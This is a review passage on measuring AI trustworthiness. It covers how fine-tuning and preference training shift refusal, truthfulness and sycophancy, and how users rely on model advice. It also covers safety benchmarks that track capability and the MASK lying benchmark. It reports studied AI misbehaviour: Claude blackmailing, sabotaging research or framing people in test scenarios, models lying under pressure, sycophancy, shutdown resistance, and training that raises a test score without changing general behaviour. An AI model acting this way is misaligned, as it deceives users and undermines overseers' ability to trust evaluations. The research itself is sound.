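Companies often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on their own material. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data in 216 runs. One measure was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Paramkusham calls this "factual calibration", but it tests factuality. The other measure was the share of 200 harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. These are the results for the two models that initially refused most of those requests.

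| Model and training data | Change in TruthfulQA score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | −0.069 | 1.5% → 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, legal | −0.008 | 1.5% → 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | −0.056 | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | −0.026 | 8.5% → 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, legal | +0.022 | 8.5% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | +0.021 | 8.5% → 11.2% |

Legal and financial training made Llama slightly more truthful and slightly less likely to refuse, so neither measure could have replaced the other. The two may still be related, since larger losses of truthfulness tend to go with larger losses of refusal across the six rows (a rank correlation of 0.77). When Paramkusham repeated the training with deliberately misleading material mixed in, the correlation was only 0.37. Six rows are too few to tell whether either correlation is meaningful.

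The first version of the paper reported that after legal training, Llama failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests. The true figure was 10.2%. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model had started to write them with a curly one, so the program missed many refusals. This error accounted for most of the large gap between truthfulness and safety in the original figures.

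In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on five ordinary datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, and more on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Llama Guard judged the answers on both benchmarks, so whether the training seemed to make the model safer depended only on the choice of questions.

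The results also depended on the evaluator. Llama Guard judges whether an answer is harmful, while SORRY-Bench's own evaluator judges whether the model complied with the request. As Llama-1B trained for longer on general instructions, its harmfulness fell and its compliance rose. Both results could be correct, since a model can answer a dangerous question with safe advice. But the two evaluators agreed more closely on larger models, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that small models' incoherent answers cause evaluation errors.

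They found clear evidence of such confusion elsewhere. Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, appeared to raise Qwen-4B's rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7%. But models trained on ARC often replied to the safety questions with a single letter, as if answering a multiple-choice question. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a one-letter answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is useless rather than dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence alongside every safety score.

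They also tried SafeLoRA, a variant of fine-tuning meant to protect safety, and chose the most accurate version of each resulting model. On GSM8K, it cut Llama-8B's harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Qwen-4B improved on both measures. On a set of science questions, Qwen-8B got worse on both, with harmful answers rising from 5.7% to 9.7%. The same method thus produced a trade-off between safety and capability, a gain on both, or a loss on both, depending on the model and the task.

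### Preference training

Developers also train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and many expected this to make the models more trustworthy in general. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using a public dataset of conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. On average and in relative terms, errors in recognising immoral acts fell by 31% (from 57% of cases to about 39%), but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed.

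The gain in ethics and the rise in bias may have the same cause. All 983 items on the ethics test described immoral acts and asked whether each was against human morality, so the right answer was always "yes". The bias test asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, which made "yes" always wrong. A model that became more inclined to say yes would therefore improve on ethics and get worse on bias. Li and colleagues explain the bias result by suggesting that preference training makes models more agreeable, but this would explain the ethics result equally well. Adding harmless acts to the ethics test would show how much of the gain came from better moral judgment.

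They also measured the models between stages and found that most of the change in bias and truthfulness came from the initial stage, when the models only imitated the preferred answers. Most of the privacy leaks came from the later stage, when the models learned from the comparisons. The term "preference training" therefore covers at least two procedures with different effects on trustworthiness.

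Later studies added calibration to the list. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same data with several methods. Training it to imitate correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while preference training and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The choice of preference data seems to matter less. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), models gave confident wrong answers to 7.7% of factual questions after training on one popular preference dataset and to 7.3% after training on another.

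Two other results concern agreeableness. *Dual Optimal* (2026) compared two published versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with preference training and one without. The version with preference training scored much higher on a scale called "trustworthiness" and lower on resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A model that is less willing to correct its user's mistakes is less trustworthy for most purposes, even if it scores higher on that scale. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes a narrower change, in which models were trained on answers rewritten in a warmer tone under instructions to keep every fact the same. The models still became less reliable and more sycophantic.

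Many developers now add a training stage that teaches models to reason step by step. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size. The reasoning models had learned from worked examples, through reinforcement learning or by imitating a stronger model.

| | Chat models | Worked examples | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
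|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to make a moral judgement | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Models that learned from worked examples became much more toxic but no more prone to stereotypes. They scored very badly on moral judgement, but they refused most of the questions, so the score is weak evidence about their ethics. The same training improved privacy, cutting the leak rate from 96.5% to 49.7% even when the prompt contained examples of leaking personal data.

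Kini and colleagues' summary chart shows all six aspects of trustworthiness getting worse after reasoning training, but it combines results from models trained in different ways. The safety result comes from the imitation models, the stereotyping result from the reinforcement learning models, and the other four from the worked-example models. The chart would show privacy improving if it used the imitation models for that result.

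### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied what happens when developers train directly for a better score. They used three fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on transcripts in which it behaved well.

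| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to this test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but didn't reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. The training therefore made the test much less useful as evidence of the model's general behaviour. Two measures that correlate across existing models may not stay correlated once developers start to train for one of them.

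Other training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations are very different from the test because Claude has no tools and nothing to gain. Training on 3 million tokens of them improved the model's test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and it led to better results on the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

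Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. The advice data supports this, because the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its principles. But the similar scenarios never went through that step, so the comparison changes both the kind of situation and how the researchers produced the answers, and it can't show how much each contributed.

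*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the idea on models with about 4 billion parameters and also found that a behaviour spreads further when the training includes the reason for it. One of the behaviours was resisting shutdown, so including reasons may help bad behaviours spread as well as good ones. A developer would still need an independent audit to find out which had spread.

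### What else the training changes

Temperature scaling isolates one property, but none of the training experiments do. Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses, how long its answers are and whether they make sense, and each of these changes can affect several scores. If truthfulness and refusals both fall after healthcare training, one fall did not necessarily cause the other.

The treatments also often change more than one thing. Paramkusham tried to preserve safety by mixing preferred answers from a preference dataset into the training data, and the share of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse rose by about 10 percentage points on average. But the legal and financial versions of this treatment also used more than four times as many domain examples as the ordinary training did. Chance had a large effect too. With one model and one dataset, three runs that differed only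 in their random seed left 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests unrefused, so a conclusion based on a single run would have been unreliable.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the side effects they found all occur because training moves a model's outputs away from the original model's, and that larger shifts do more harm. The evidence is mixed. On toxicity prompts, imitation shifted a small model's outputs slightly more than reinforcement learning did, yet the imitation models were much less toxic on average.

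Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Li and colleagues expected their results to hold for larger models because earlier research had found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy. But that research measured how trustworthy models are, not how training changes them. Even between small models, the direction of an effect often differed, as it did for SafeLoRA, so these experiments give little basis for predicting the direction in much larger models.

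Kutasov and colleagues worked with commercial models, mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized ones. Anthropic has since applied their methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements, but the researchers say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Other labs would have to repeat the experiments with their own data and audits to show whether the results depend on how Anthropic trains its models.

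## Studies of what users trust

A developer can make a model better calibrated or more robust without its users noticing. Some researchers therefore study the users, asking how much they trust a system or recording whether they follow its advice. Some papers treat the results as a measure of the system's trustworthiness.

### Ratings, agreement and appropriate reliance

To measure trust with a rating scale, researchers ask people how far they agree with statements about a system, usually from 1 to 5, and combine the answers into a trust score. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people completed a rating scale of this kind. Their trust scores rose when the system gave an explanation, whichever of three formats it used.

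What people say they do can differ from what they do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, most of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. Participants said they used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Trust can also differ from use, as it did for students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking an expert.

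The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the system's. Some of these matches would occur without the system's advice. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who answered without the AI still gave the same answer as it did 58% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw its answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an alternative called the switch fraction, which measures how often people change their initial answer to the system's after seeing its advice.

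Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures the two parts separately. Suppose the nurses in the hospital example choose an urgency level, see the model's suggestion and then make a final decision. In 20 cases the nurse is wrong at first and the model is right, and the nurse switches in 15 of them (75%). In 10 cases the nurse is right at first and the model is wrong, and the nurse keeps the right answer in only 4 (40%). The nurses switch in 21 of the 30 cases, so the switch fraction is 70%, which does not show that they handle bad advice much worse than good advice. All these figures leave out cases in which the nurse and the model make the same mistake, because they don't disagree.

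Researchers don't agree on names for reliance outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds three common views of reliance, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares their labels. When someone gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, this is "appropriate reliance" under one view and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

### Why high trust can be a warning

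Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, and a user follows 90 of its answers. Even if those include all 60 right answers, the other 30 must be wrong. The table compares this best case with a user who follows 90% of the answers but can't tell which are right, and with a more selective user.

| User | Right advice followed (of 60) | Wrong advice followed (of 40) | Agreement | Final answers right |
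|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90%, best case | 60 | 30 | 90% | 70% |
| Follows 90%, can't tell good from bad | 54 | 36 | 90% | 58% |
| Selective | 54 | 10 | 64% | 84% |

A researcher who measured trustworthiness by agreement would get the best result from the users who accept at least three-quarters of the system's errors. Whenever agreement is higher than the system's accuracy, the difference is the minimum share of all the advice that was wrong but followed anyway. Here, agreement is 90% and accuracy is 60%, so 40% of the advice was wrong and users followed at least 30%.

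High agreement doesn't prove that the user is careless. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad would do slightly better by following all of it, getting 60% right. But the hospital would still need to know that its nurses were accepting most of the model's errors, whether the remedy is a better model or more time to check its advice.

### What readers infer from a model's answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well a model's responses convey its confidence to readers. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They couldn't see the model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to the answer.

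| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Readers' estimates were also much worse calibrated than the models' confidence, and on multiple-choice questions readers mostly overestimated how often the models were right.

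In a second set of experiments, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. Readers were rightly less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". They were more confident when it was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of certainty, typically nine words in all.

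Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates a system that words its answers to match its confidence, but the readers did not use such a system.

However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps little when the reader has no better source. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

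Participants in the earlier medical experiment could also search the web for other sources. The fictional search engine answered four of the eight questions correctly. For two groups, half of its answers began with an expression of doubt.

| | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
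| Final answers right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Desire to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

When the system said "I'm not sure", people agreed with its answers less often and were more accurate. They were also less keen to use the system, though the phrase had no significant effect on how trustworthy they thought it was. A developer who judged the change by people's desire to use the system would remove the phrase, even though it made them more accurate. When the system said "It's not clear" instead, the effects were not significant.

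Kim and colleagues assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to include them than right ones. The expressions probably helped by making people more cautious in general, which was useful because the system was wrong half of the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same caution might do more harm than good.

### Whether better confidence helps

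Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrating a model changes how much people trust and follow its forecasts. They showed people forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan, and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Calibrating the model cut its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Trust ratings didn't change significantly, and people's decisions followed the forecasts about as closely as before.

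Each participant saw only 20 forecasts, so an average gap of 9 percentage points amounts to fewer than two outcomes. With 30 or 35 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect. It is better evidence that people don't notice modest improvements in calibration than that calibration makes no difference to them.

Nizri and colleagues exaggerated calibrated probabilities to offset people's known tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Their formula turns a calibrated 80% into about 94%. People's decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the probabilities were exaggerated in this way. The forecasts that influenced people most were therefore deliberately miscalibrated, and they would score worse on an ECE calculated from the displayed probabilities.

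With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a model's poor calibration. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right. Their only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence, and they learned the outcome immediately after each judgment.

| AI's confidence | Judgements right, first 10 trials | Judgements right, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
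| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In the first three conditions, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, and people reached nearly the same accuracy. This suggests that users with good feedback need this separation (high AUROC) more than they need low calibration error (ECE). Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of that group still scored below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials.

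The conditions were unusually favourable. From the AI's confidence, an ideal observer could have correctly judged, 97% of the time, whether the AI was right. This is a far clearer signal than the models tested by Steyvers and colleagues gave. A nurse may also wait days to learn whether an urgency level was right, or never find out. Even the standard version was not calibrated in the usual sense, because it was almost always right when its stated confidence was 73%. The experiment therefore compares several kinds of miscalibration and doesn't show what perfect calibration would add.

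The way a system displays its uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers with no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. Shading raised agreement with the answers from 67.4% to 73.0% (odds ratio 1.62), as people accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. Scores for each step made people less likely to open links or search the web. No display significantly changed accuracy or overall trust ratings.

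Villavicencio and colleagues calculated the shading from the probabilities of the model's words but prompted the model to generate the other scores, so the differences between groups may reflect where the numbers came from as well as how they were displayed. The researchers also suspect that the model was overconfident, in which case the displays would have given people little reason to doubt its wrong answers.

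### Whether explanations help

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) combines the results of many studies and reports a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and users' trust. Explainability would then account for only about 4% of the variation in trust, and the correlation doesn't show whether the extra trust went to systems that deserved it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked at right and wrong answers separately. They split 125 people into five equal groups and showed them an AI's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves.

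| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for written reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The advantage of two-sided arguments is also uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and the fall in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

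People found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the full reasoning in 57%. But a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so it couldn't show how the first model reached that answer. Users' ratings are therefore a poor measure of explanation faithfulness. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

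Other kinds of explanation may be more useful. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions. The AI's stated certainty had a larger effect (partial eta squared of 0.12) than whether its advice was right (0.03). Partial eta squared is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for. Neither experiment compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, so it is unclear whether making explanations more faithful would improve reliance.

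### Turning judgements into a trust score

Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Trust*, combine people's judgements into a score from 0 to 10. For each of five aspects (fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety), a rater picks one to three risks from a list. The rater then rates each risk from 0 to 10 on how unlikely it is, how little harm it would do and how easily someone would detect it. The risk's score is the cube root of the product of these three ratings, so ratings of 4, 4 and 8 give 5.04. The overall score is a weighted average of the five aspects.

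Ten machine learning researchers rated three models and three datasets. The average scores ranged from 6.89 for LARa, a dataset of warehouse workers' movements, to 3.12 for DukeMTMC, a set of campus recordings that its creators withdrew because the people in them hadn't known they were being filmed. GPT-3 scored 3.19.

Rutinowski and colleagues see clear overlaps between the ratings but don't calculate an agreement coefficient. The raters disagreed most about the overall score for DukeMTMC: some gave it 0 and two gave it 5. Their scores for the safety of YOLO, a model that finds objects in images, covered almost the whole scale. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because two raters can choose different risks for the same aspect, and participants said scores in the middle of the scale were hard to tell apart.

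Rutinowski and colleagues say that nobody should trust a system with a critical score of 0 on any aspect. But their formula sets only that aspect's score to 0, so with equal weights the system could still score 8 out of 10.

### The case for measuring users

Users' trust ratings and their agreement with a system's advice can't show whether the system deserves trust. Measures of appropriate reliance check whether users follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They come closer, but only because the researcher already knows which advice was right. Users do notice some failures. In a study by Nizri and colleagues, people put the least trust in the system whose forecasts were paired with random outcomes. But these participants saw the outcome of every forecast, which many users of real systems never do.

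Even so, a property that nobody can perceive or act on may do little for the person relying on the system. A nurse who saw only GPT-4o mini's explanations would lose most of the information in its internal confidence, as the readers did, and testing the model alone would not reveal that loss. The argument is strongest for confidence and explanations, which help only if someone uses them. Robustness to typing errors, however, protects patients even if no nurse notices it.

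User studies can also show whether people do better with a system than without it. In the medical experiment, people did better on their own than with the AI that expressed no doubt. No one could have predicted this from the AI's 50% accuracy alone, because people who recognised its errors would have done no worse with it.

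## General capability and claims of safety progress

Suppose a developer trains a larger model on more data, and the model's score on a truthfulness benchmark rises from 60% to 75%. The developer can announce progress in safety, even though it only made the model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many safety benchmarks allow this. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, which a developer can do without meaning to mislead anyone. The paper tested the benchmarks' discriminant validity, or whether their scores measure anything beyond general capability.

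### How the study measured capability

The study covered 27 base models and 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, and its main results are for the chat models. For these, Ren and colleagues took three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They rescaled every benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
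2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. A model's value on this first component is its capabilities score.
3. They arranged the results of each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated their rank correlation with the capabilities score.

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, so most of them ranked the models similarly. If the 12 weights were equal, each would be 0.29 (their squares must add up to 1), and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

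Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, correlate at 0.815. Ren and colleagues used this figure as a yardstick and treated correlations below 0.40 as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

### Truthfulness, ethics and adversarial tests

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
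|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
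| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typing errors, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.66 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests inside prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| GCG | Refusing harmful requests followed by a computer-optimised string | −0.28 |

A developer could raise the first three scores just by training a bigger model. The two ethics results go in opposite directions. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI test what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to correlate with capability, but they warn against relying on that distinction without calculating the correlation.

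Adversarial tests also differ in whether scores rise with general capability, although researchers describe them all as tests of robustness. Scores on the ordinary language tasks underlying AdvGLUE correlated with capability at 0.62, and scores on the versions with typing errors and paraphrases at 0.66, so the changes did not separate robustness from capability. More capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Tests of image models showed a similar split. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models find difficult, correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.98, while resistance to calculated attacks correlated with it at −0.42. Hesse and colleagues found a positive relation between such resistance and accuracy across 326 classifiers. The negative figure comes from Ren and colleagues, who used 63 adversarially trained models, a group in which developers may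 have given up some accuracy for robustness.

Ren and colleagues count the negative correlations as low, which is a little misleading. Sycophancy has a correlation of −0.67 with capability, which is as strong as the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks, except that more capable models do worse. A developer can't use such a test to present greater capability as greater safety, but the test still isn't independent of capability. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models. The 0.81 for TruthfulQA is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the −0.31 for human jailbreaks is compatible with no correlation.

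### Two measures of calibration, two conclusions

For calibration, Ren and colleagues used the Brier score and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, and compared each with accuracy on the same dataset instead of with the capabilities score. RMS calibration error is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root of the average.

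| Correlation with accuracy | Chat models, MMLU | Base models, MMLU | Image models, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.201 | 0.025 | 0.152 |

Calibration looks like the same property as accuracy when it is measured by Brier score, but like a separate property when it is measured by calibration error. The main reason is that a model's accuracy counts directly towards only the Brier score.

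Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy usually stays about the same. For comparing models, they recommend RMS calibration error, though a model could score perfectly on it by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. A correlation of 0.201 does not establish that accuracy and calibration error are unrelated, because with about 26 models the true value could be as high as 0.55. Yang and colleagues also found a much stronger relation between accuracy and ECE when they compared models in pairs.

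### When a correlated benchmark is still valid

A safety property can improve with capability. A model that knows more medicine will repeat fewer medical myths, and a patient who asks it about vaccines is better off, whatever caused the improvement. Truthfulness is clearly related to knowledge, so TruthfulQA's 0.81 correlation with general capability can't show that the benchmark is invalid.

Ren and colleagues mostly agree. Their main argument is about credit and research priorities. If a benchmark captures a real safety property that rises with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property anyway, so they think safety researchers should work on problems that will persist as capability grows. In their view, a developer should claim progress in safety only for gains beyond those that capability alone would bring. They also say that a low correlation with capability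 doesn't make a benchmark good. In places, though, they take a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". The correlation can't support that, because it would be just as high if capability caused a real improvement in safety.

More capable models are not necessarily safer overall. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model gets a better safety score by knowing less. Safety scores on its three parts had correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88, so more capable models tended to score worse. The same extra training can make a model more truthful while also making it more dangerous.

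Researchers could agree to compare safety methods only on the same underlying model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that developers would comply. They cite BBQ, a test of social bias with two kinds of question. The text doesn't contain the answer to the ambiguous questions, so a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. BBQ's creators included the other questions, which the text does answer, as a comparison. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.37, and scores on the answerable ones at 0.77. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on the answerable questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design.

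The correlations also describe only the models in the study, which ranged from very weak to among the best open models of their time. Today's leading models are much closer together in capability, so a similar analysis of them could give weaker correlations. The direction of a correlation can also change. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they had learned more of people's common misconceptions, but the trend later reversed.

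### Separating honesty from accuracy

A year later, another team led by Ren built a test with this kind of control, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines lying as stating something that contradicts one's own belief in order to make someone else accept it. Under this definition, a model can be wrong without lying, and can lie even if it is well informed. The paper takes a model's "belief" to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie, which avoids the question of whether models believe things as people do.

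The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that researchers can check whether developers have trained on the rest. One concerns the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

1. Researchers give the model a prompt that creates pressure to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a different figure.
2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two more indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
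3. Another language model extracts the figure from each response. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). A single "truthfulness" score combining accuracy and honesty would have hidden these opposite trends.

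The scoring may exaggerate the fall. A model with no consistent belief can't count as lying, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent answers more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 40% of the examples and lies in half of those, while a large one has a consistent belief in 90% and lies in 40% of those. The small model's lying rate is 20% and the large one's is 36%, although the large model lies less often when it has a belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies either, so a model can score better by avoiding the question.

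Checks on the method were fairly reassuring. The benchmark's results matched hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its answers agreed with the benchmark's results in 83.6% of cases.

### Separating capability from size

The first component in *Safetywashing* may measure something narrower than capability. TruthfulQA correlated with it at 0.81 and with training compute at 0.83, so the component might mostly reflect how large the models were and how long they had trained. Kearns compared three statistical models to examine this problem, using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores.

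Latent factor models, which psychologists use to study human abilities, explain test scores by a few hidden capabilities. They don't account for size, because people's size doesn't predict their test scores. When researchers apply them to language models, the strongest "capability" they find largely reflects the number of parameters. Observational scaling laws, which computer scientists developed, use principal components to predict performance on new tasks. They have the same problem, and they also assume that benchmark scores contain no measurement error.

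Kearns's structured capabilities model combines scaling laws with a latent factor model. A language model's size influences a set of capabilities, which influence its scores, with some error. The structured model fitted the data better than a latent factor model once Kearns accounted for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling laws did.

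Kearns applied the model to reasoning tasks, not safety benchmarks. A natural next step would be to add safety benchmarks, which could show whether a group of safety scores still varies together after accounting for size. A correlation between one benchmark and one capabilities score can't show this.

### From a test result to "our most aligned model"

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and found no broad safety test that all developers of leading models apply in the same way. Each developer's safety claims therefore depend on its own choice of tests. The paper recommends reporting capability, robust behaviour and openness separately. With each result it recorded of an attack on a model, it also noted who judged the result and how many attempts the attacker had.

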